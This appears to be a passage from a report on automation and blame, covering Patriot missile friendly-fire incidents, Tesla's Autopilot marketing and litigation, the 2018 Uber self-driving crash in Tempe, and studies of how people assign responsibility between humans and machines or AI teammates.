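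In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Army bought its software. The contractor, Raytheon, worked through a fixed sequence from requirements to final testing. Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, including the difficult identifications. The Army did not test whether operators could do this until near the end, when changing the basic design was no longer practical. This resembles Bainbridge's account of operators inheriting the tasks that designers couldn't automate.

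Nobody was punished for either shootdown. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and showed hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. The tactical director came close to becoming a moral crumple zone, but Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was justified. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible either.

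### What a crew would have needed to refuse

Both times, a person was present who could in principle have prevented the launch. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) asks why people in the Tornado case made the decisions they did. To hold fire, the crew would have needed a reason to doubt the icon.

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in thirty days, compared with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system mistook only one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would report about two false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so roughly 18% of the missiles it reported would be friendly aircraft. The actual record was similar, with two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units hitting allied aircraft. A crew could therefore be right that the computer almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile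 and still have nearly a one-in-five chance of killing an ally by firing at a reported missile. The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles, since the only target that US crews engaged as one was the Tornado.

The calculation is rough, because one flight may pass several batteries and two errors are too few to give a reliable rate. But even without an exact figure, crews could know that friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. They needed training to use this fact when interpreting the icon on the screen.

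Even if the crew had doubted the computer, they would have needed a way to check it. Their IFF query added little, since the lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria for a hostile missile. A direct link to headquarters might have given them independent evidence, such as the position of a known returning aircraft. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries agreed, which seemed to be independent evidence, but the operators would have needed to know whether both could be making the same mistake.

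The easiest way to refuse would have been to wait, and the British board thought that even waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for their radar, and if it had been real, waiting too long could have killed them. They needed to know how long they could safely wait, and they had been trained to engage early. The tactical director needed to know something more basic, that making a launcher ready would fire it.

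US policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley notes that nobody had clearly defined it. In practice, it could mean little more than having someone at the controls. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had authority to hold fire but little evidence to justify doing so. In Hawley's version of the F/A-18 case, a person gave an order that started an engagement they didn't intend.

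More human control also increases the risk that missiles will get through. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking every target. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There was often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile landed, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much damage the restriction might have allowed.

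### What the Army changed

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team recommended redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and requiring more expertise of them. The Defense Science Board wanted confusing training scenarios, with surprises that crews had not been briefed on. Hawley and Mares added that replaying the 2003 incidents would not be enough, because the next anomaly might look different. Crews had to learn to recognise when the system might be wrong without distrusting everything it reported.

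The first big trial of new arrangements went badly. In 2005 and 2006, the Army prepared a unit to test revised Patriot software and a larger battalion-level coordination centre meant to give commanders a better picture of the air battle. The unit completed its training without reaching the required standard. Hawley reported that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The request to release the software mostly left out these human problems. The Army's independent evaluator could require managers to plan repairs to faulty equipment, but could not require the commands in charge of training to plan fixes for training problems.

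By 2017, the Army had added oversight to firing decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to query the computer's classifications. But the Army had not made courses substantially longer or implemented Hawley's proposals for a new kind of training.

*Patriot Wars* compares the Army's training with research on expertise, which suggests that a job this complex needs more, though Hawley doesn't say how many hours competence takes. Crews also need long practice on hard cases, but the Army moved people out of hands-on roles before they became proficient. Hawley and Mares cite more than ten years of Navy research that began after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It concluded that operators with marginal skills can't build an adequate picture of a battle, however good their equipment is.

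The changes therefore only partly lasted. In 2017, Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that researchers have since built and validated to give less experienced crews practice with complex cases. It addresses the lack of difficult practice, but it can't keep experienced operators in the job.

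Similar mistakes still happen outside the Patriot force. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two Navy jets returning from Yemen for anti-ship missiles and fired at both, Task & Purpose reported. They shot down one, whose aviators ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

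## Tesla's driver assistance and the names it was sold under

The Patriot crews had a training course, though it taught them to trust the computer too much. People who buy a car with driver assistance often get no training. They work out what the system can do from its name, the company's website, the manual, the on-screen messages and their first few weeks of driving. Tesla sold its systems as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In 2025 a California regulator found that both names misled buyers, and a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a death in a crash involving Autopilot.

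### What a Level 2 system leaves to the driver

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both Level 2, which means they steer and control speed at the same time. Level 2 systems usually combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, with lane centering, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout and step in when the system gets something wrong. The system itself monitors the road only at Level 3 and above.

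A Level 2 system can become unable to handle a situation without much warning. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) gives two examples. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that car insurers fund.) If the vehicle ahead goes over the crest of a hill, the sensors may stop detecting it, and the driver has to be ready to brake. If the lane markings disappear, the driver has to steer.

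Tesla's Autopilot matches the speed of traffic and helps steer within a marked lane, while Full Self-Driving also responds to stop signs and traffic lights, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The driver has the same job with both, but if Bainbridge is right, it is probably harder to do well with the more capable system.

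From May 2021, the sales text on Tesla's website said its driver assistance system was designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A car that could do this would be at Level 4 or 5. Tesla's cars could not do it then "and cannot now", the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

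### What drivers thought the names meant

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested how much a name alone affects what people think is safe. In 2018 the IIHS telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers and asked each about two of five Level 2 product names, chosen at random. Roughly 800 people answered for each name. The names were Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, which Audi and Acura used. Interviewers did not mention the brands or explain what the systems did.

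In the survey, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with no more than 33% for any other name. Autopilot also had the highest percentage for every other behaviour, including texting, reading a book and looking at the scenery. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

Because the interviewers assigned names at random, the differences must come from the names and whatever people associated with them. Those associations could include news about Tesla, since some respondents probably recognised the Autopilot name. Few had any experience of such systems, so the survey mainly measured first impressions. Respondents also misjudged Super Cruise, but by underestimating it. It was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, yet at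 most a third of respondents thought it would be safe to do so.

People who use a system every week can judge it by experience as well as by its name. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed regular users of three of these products. The table combines their figures with details of each system from IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

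| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users surveyed | 200 | 202 | 202 |
| Comfortable treating it as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods | Yes | No | No |
| Locks out drivers who keep ignoring warnings | Yes | Yes | No |
| What happens to lane centering if the driver steers a little | Pauses | Switches off | Stays on |

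Super Cruise ranked above Autopilot, although its name had made a much weaker impression on the public, which suggests that the name was not the main influence on regular users. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, and the car let its drivers do the same on the road. The low figure for ProPILOT Assist may reflect its more modest name, but it may also reflect the system's design, which requires hands on the wheel and leaves more of the steering to the driver.

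The owners also differed in age. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and both groups were mostly men. Mueller and colleagues think system design contributed to the results but warn that the findings may not generalise to other drivers. Owners can also be "comfortable treating" a car as self-driving without believing that it is. Some of those who were comfortable may have known the rule and ignored it, and better information would do little to change their behaviour.

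### The California case

California's DMV can suspend a company's licences to make and sell cars if its advertising is misleading. The DMV alleged that Tesla had advertised its cars as having, or being able to have, features that amounted to autonomous driving. It began investigating Tesla in May 2021 and filed an administrative complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), though the DMV's own summary dates its accusations to November 2023.

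In its early defence, Tesla argued that the DMV had implicitly approved the names by knowing about them for years without objecting. It also argued that the state's rules on advertising autonomous vehicles restricted truthful speech, which the US Constitution protects. These arguments had little to do with what drivers believed.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision in November. In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without the driver's "constant, undivided attention", and that this belief was wrong.

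The judge treated the two names differently, according to *FSD false advertising case* by Electrek, a trade site openly hostile to Tesla's marketing. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false", although Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. The judge did not find "Autopilot" plainly false, but placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead while keeping some deniability.

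Almost half of the drivers in Teoh's survey thought the name "Autopilot" meant they could let go of the wheel. Tesla defends the name by comparing the system to an aircraft autopilot, which does much of the flying but still needs a pilot. This defence is reasonable on its face, because the word describes a Level 2 system quite well to anyone who knows how cockpits work. But a car buyer may know only that planes fly on autopilot, whereas airline pilots have had long training in what theirs does.

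Tesla also said that the line about trips with no action required described its plans for the future, but the judge pointed out that the line was in the present tense. Other sales text suggested that only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy, which would lead a reader to think the technology was ready.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The judge also considered making Tesla repay customers, but the case had not established any measurable financial loss. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

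Tesla replied publicly that no customer had come forward to say there was a problem. WardsAuto had reported that the DMV's examples for the judge included user complaints, though both statements could be true if no customer testified. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that nobody was misled, because an owner who overestimates the car and has never had a crash has no reason to complain.

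Some buyers sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge in California allowed them to proceed as a group, partly because Tesla sells directly to the public and its website was usually the only written source of details about the packages. The judge inferred that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars on a package would have read the description there, in a passage quoted in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). The Ninth Circuit appeals court later overturned this decision because it found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The appeals court did not decide whether the statement was false.

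On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). By then Tesla had gone further than the order required, dropping Autopilot as a separate product across the US and Canada in January and offering Full Self-Driving (Supervised) only as a $99 monthly subscription.

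In a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla had also asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" called the company a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The suit appears to be undecided. Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never showed that any Californian was actually confused. It adds that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that the car is not autonomous, according to Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

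The judge had some survey evidence about confusion, including a poll by Tesla's own polling expert. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* says that even this poll found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. If that figure is right, most buyers understood the names well enough, but the confusion among the rest is a serious problem because the cars share the road with other people.

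### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on near Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and across a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing next to the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and left Angulo with broken bones and a brain injury.

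McGee's account of the crash changed over time. At the scene he told police, "I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down", according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). He did not mention trusting the car then. At the trial six years later he said, "I trusted the technology too much" (Michigan Public, 2025). He had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. By the trial he had settled a separate suit that the victims' side had brought against him. His later account may well be true, since few people would look away for long at that speed without expecting the car to cope, but a driver in his position also has reason to put some of the blame on the car.

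Tesla blamed the crash on a distracted driver and said Autopilot had nothing to do with it, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame the company at all. Benavides was the first of these trials in which the victim was outside the car, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out, so the jury could not blame her for misunderstanding the system.

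Before the trial, federal judge Beth Bloom allowed the jury to hear claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its risks. She wrote that McGee's admission that he was driving unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, given what he expected Autopilot to do. She dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

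The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that Tesla should have made Autopilot switch off as soon as a driver showed signs of distraction, and should have blocked it on smaller roads it was not designed for. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, testified that Tesla had not done enough to prevent misuse. Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reported that in 2019 the company was not using geofencing, which limits a feature to approved roads.

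In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned most of the fault to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which pay for the victims' losses, was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is therefore meant as punishment and does not depend directly on its share of the fault.

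McGee doesn't fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone very well. He could have braked or steered at any moment, and he could have kept his eyes on the road. Still, the jury did not accept that his failure excused Tesla, which had designed the system and could have limited where and how he used it.

The jury decided on design and warnings, after the judge had removed the misrepresentation claim, so Electrek goes too far in treating the verdict as proof that Tesla's marketing misled drivers. McGee may have got his belief from the name, Tesla's other claims, or months in which the car had stopped when it needed to.

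Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, and after the verdict it settled at least four other Autopilot crash suits. It appealed the Benavides judgment to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

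Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects to a legal duty to fit features that are not yet standard in the industry. Super Cruise was already using a camera to check where drivers were looking in 2019, while Autopilot did not do so until 2021. One competitor therefore had this safeguard at the time of the crash, though that doesn't make it standard.

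The size of the punitive award is a separate dispute. The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury blamed the driver most. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages. That would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages.

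### Did the warnings cancel the name?

Tesla answered in both cases that it had told drivers the truth. In Benavides it pointed to the owner's manual and to the prompts drivers see when they switch Autopilot on, which remind them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. The IIHS agreed in 2019 that the manual clearly called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", but its president, David Harkey, said the message had not reached everybody. Bloom let the failure-to-warn claim go ahead partly because an owner might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

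The prompts are harder to miss, but their effect was limited. If it is impossible to use Autopilot without seeing the warnings, as Tesla says, then the regular users in the IIHS survey had seen them many times, and 42% were still comfortable treating the car as self-driving. The figure might have been higher without the warnings, but the survey can't show how much they helped because no group used Autopilot without them. Teoh's survey has the opposite limitation, because respondents heard the names without any warnings. To separate the effects of the name and the warnings, researchers would have to vary both and observe how people drive.

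Even a driver who reads every message may not understand what it means. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes with a Level 2 system. Half of them first got a short explanation of the dashboard icons. Most of the untrained volunteers struggled to tell when lane centering was inactive. Many of the trained ones could tell, but often couldn't say why it had stopped. Most people in both groups had trouble when the system had not detected a vehicle that was still out of range, a situation in which a driver may need to brake.

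A driver can't simply forget warnings that the car enforces. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and refused to restart. Some of them had mistaken a brief pause for a lockout, but the figure still suggests that many had ignored repeated reminders. Some users also admitted trying to get round the safeguards. McGee, too, had reportedly set off Autopilot's inattention warnings. Most users still found the reminders helpful and said they felt safer with them, so annoyance is a poor reason for a company to leave them out.

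### Would a different name change how people drive?

California's order is based on what the names led consumers to believe. The DMV did not have to show that a new name would prevent crashes, and the evidence in these cases doesn't establish that it would. Teoh's survey makes it plausible that a new name would lower new buyers' initial expectations, but it measured what people said was safe, not what they did on the road. Teoh also cautions that people can't learn how to use a system from its name alone.

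Comparing Tesla's crashes before and after February 2026 would not settle the question either. The company dropped one product and changed how it sold the other around the time it changed its wording, and people who bought the old "Autopilot" are still driving those cars with the habits they formed. The software also keeps changing. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after linking Full Self-Driving to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. It is looking at cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes. An accurate name might make drivers readier to catch such errors, but it would not prevent them.

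For regular users, the design of the controls may matter more than the label. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compared owners by whether their cars let them make small steering corrections without switching off the assistance. Those with this shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free at moments most people would find unnerving. These results, too, reflect what drivers said they would do, and people who choose different cars may differ in other ways. Still, they suggest that shared steering could influence drivers every time they touch the wheel, whereas a name mostly influences them before they buy the car.

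## The Uber test car death in Tempe and experiments on who gets blamed

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, was an employee with three weeks of training, unlike most Tesla drivers, who are customers and learn about their cars as they go. Her job was to watch the car drive and take over if it made a mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Vasquez eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber, which had built the software and decided how to supervise it, faced no criminal charge.

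The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal fault.

### What the software detected

Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. The software did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. It tracked other road users with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was doing about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.

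| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately staying still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
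| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from how objects of that type usually move. Vehicles, for example, usually keep to their lane. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as an object that had just appeared, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

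The car's software never classified the woman it hit as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted by default that she would cross, because she was not at a crosswalk. It could have predicted this only by tracking her movement continuously. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its training course taught operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

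### Why the car did not brake

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take very hard or very sudden braking. Because Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, the software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began.

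If the software could still prevent the crash after that second, it braked as hard as Uber allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Without the one-second delay, the car would have slowed only to between 30 and 35 mph before impact, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, because Uber also limited how quickly the software could increase the braking. The software had lost far more time by failing to predict Herzberg's path. When Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that kept an object's past positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

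The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and that the braking system had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Uber was able to resolve the conflict between its system and Volvo's once it gave the problem priority. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018,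 it had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should control the brakes.

### The operator and her supervision

Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off, for 34% of the time the car was moving. During her first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

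Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Her explanations have varied, but in all of them she was not watching the road. She told the NTSB that she had been using Uber's tablet, which logged unusual events, but the tablet recorded no activity at the time. In court, according to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

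An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

Vasquez had practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, and had since completed the route 73 times with the software driving, so a lack of training doesn't explain what happened. The NTSB blamed automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails. On this view, she learned to relax during the earlier trips, despite her training. This is plausible, but the evidence only shows where she looked. She may have thought that the car would stop for a pedestrian, or simply not have considered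 it. In the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, people's attention faded after half an hour of dull watching, but Vasquez was already looking down at the console before the car reached a public road.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that the tablet had made logging simple, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person might have seen Herzberg and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

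A camera in each car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The division had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who also did that job, had no experience in safety management.

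After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift. It also expanded its training and made operators sign the phone policy separately, but the larger changes were to the job itself. The NTSB thought these measures only "begin" to address the problem. When the NTSB reported, Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which makes it hard to judge how well the measures worked.

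### Who faced charges

Local prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation but did not explain why. That finding removed Maricopa County's conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case for it to consider other charges. Polk also doubted that the crash video showed what a driver would have seen, and asked for an expert analysis.

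Tempe police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). Meyer (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, which he said made a crash "not a question of if but when".

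The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to address their complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight. The state let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission, as long as someone could take control.

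### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, through news coverage that concentrates on the person closest to the failure.

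One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but misleading instruments made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in one of the main tanks. For weeks, managers had also put up with a fault in the pipes that led to the accident. The press still blamed human error in its headlines.

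Those operators were studying their instruments, which gave them the wrong information. Vasquez had a clear view of the road but didn't look at it. She could have turned off the television show, even though she couldn't control how the software classified a pedestrian. She therefore deserves some of the blame, even if we call her a crumple zone.

The idea fits the rest of the case better. Uber, not Vasquez, decided to have operators work alone, switch off the Volvo's automatic braking and leave the recordings unwatched, and it did so knowing that operators sometimes used their phones. It employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, so even if each one seldom looked away, it could expect someone to be looking away when the software failed. Although Vasquez could have prevented this crash by paying attention, only Uber could have made the whole operation safe when an operator's attention lapsed.

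Uber and the operator can both be responsible, since blaming one doesn't lessen what the other did. A civil jury can also divide the fault, as the one in Benavides did between Tesla and its driver, but the Tempe prosecution had only one defendant. RAND cites the Tempe case as an example of gaps in the law, which depends on finding a person who had intent and control. Polk gave no reasons, so there is no way to know whether Uber avoided charges because there was an inattentive operator to blame.

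### Blame when a driver and a car both fail

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reported experiments on a similar situation in the month of the crash. The figures here come from that preprint, not the 2020 journal version. Participants read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most stories, the car had a main driver and a standby driver who could override the main one, and each could be a person or a machine.

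In some stories, the main driver was steering safely until the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and blamed a machine about as much as a person. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both were at fault, and participants blamed the machine less than the person.

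The drop is clearest when the machine makes the same mistake with and without a person sharing the driving. In the first study, a machine acting as main driver got a blame score of 68.0 when the standby driver was another machine and 57.2 when the standby driver was a person. In the second, a fully autonomous car scored 75.6. When a person was there to take over and failed to, the machine scored 59.5 and the person about 70. The scores combine ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death, and the machine's scores also combine ratings of the car and the company that made it.

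This supports Elish's idea, because participants blamed the machine and its maker less when a person was present. They rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the result. The effect did not appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with the makers of faulty cars, and suggest that federal rules may be needed.

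The second kind of story resembles Tempe, where the software drove towards Herzberg and the operator didn't step in. But the stories did not include a television show, disabled brakes or a decision to cut staff. A juror who heard these details might blame both Vasquez and Uber more, and the experiments can't show which of them would get more of the blame.

### Blame in a team with an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied blame for mistakes in office work rather than driving. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that approved loans at a bank. The team was either an employee and an AI system or two employees. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, but participants weren't told which member had made it.

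Participants divided responsibility with sliders from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee). In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else.

| Study | Participants | Mistake | Employee | Score with AI teammate | Score with human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
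| 2 | 602 in total | Falsified client information | Someone else | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 or 14.2 |
| 2 | | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not afford | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 601 in total | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

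(Nyilasy and colleagues give two slightly different values for one average in Study 2.)

In every comparison, the employee got more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human. This held even when participants were judging themselves, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. The AI sometimes still got the larger share. In the first study, participants assigned themselves 47.8 points, which was more than they would have taken with a human colleague but slightly less than half of the total.

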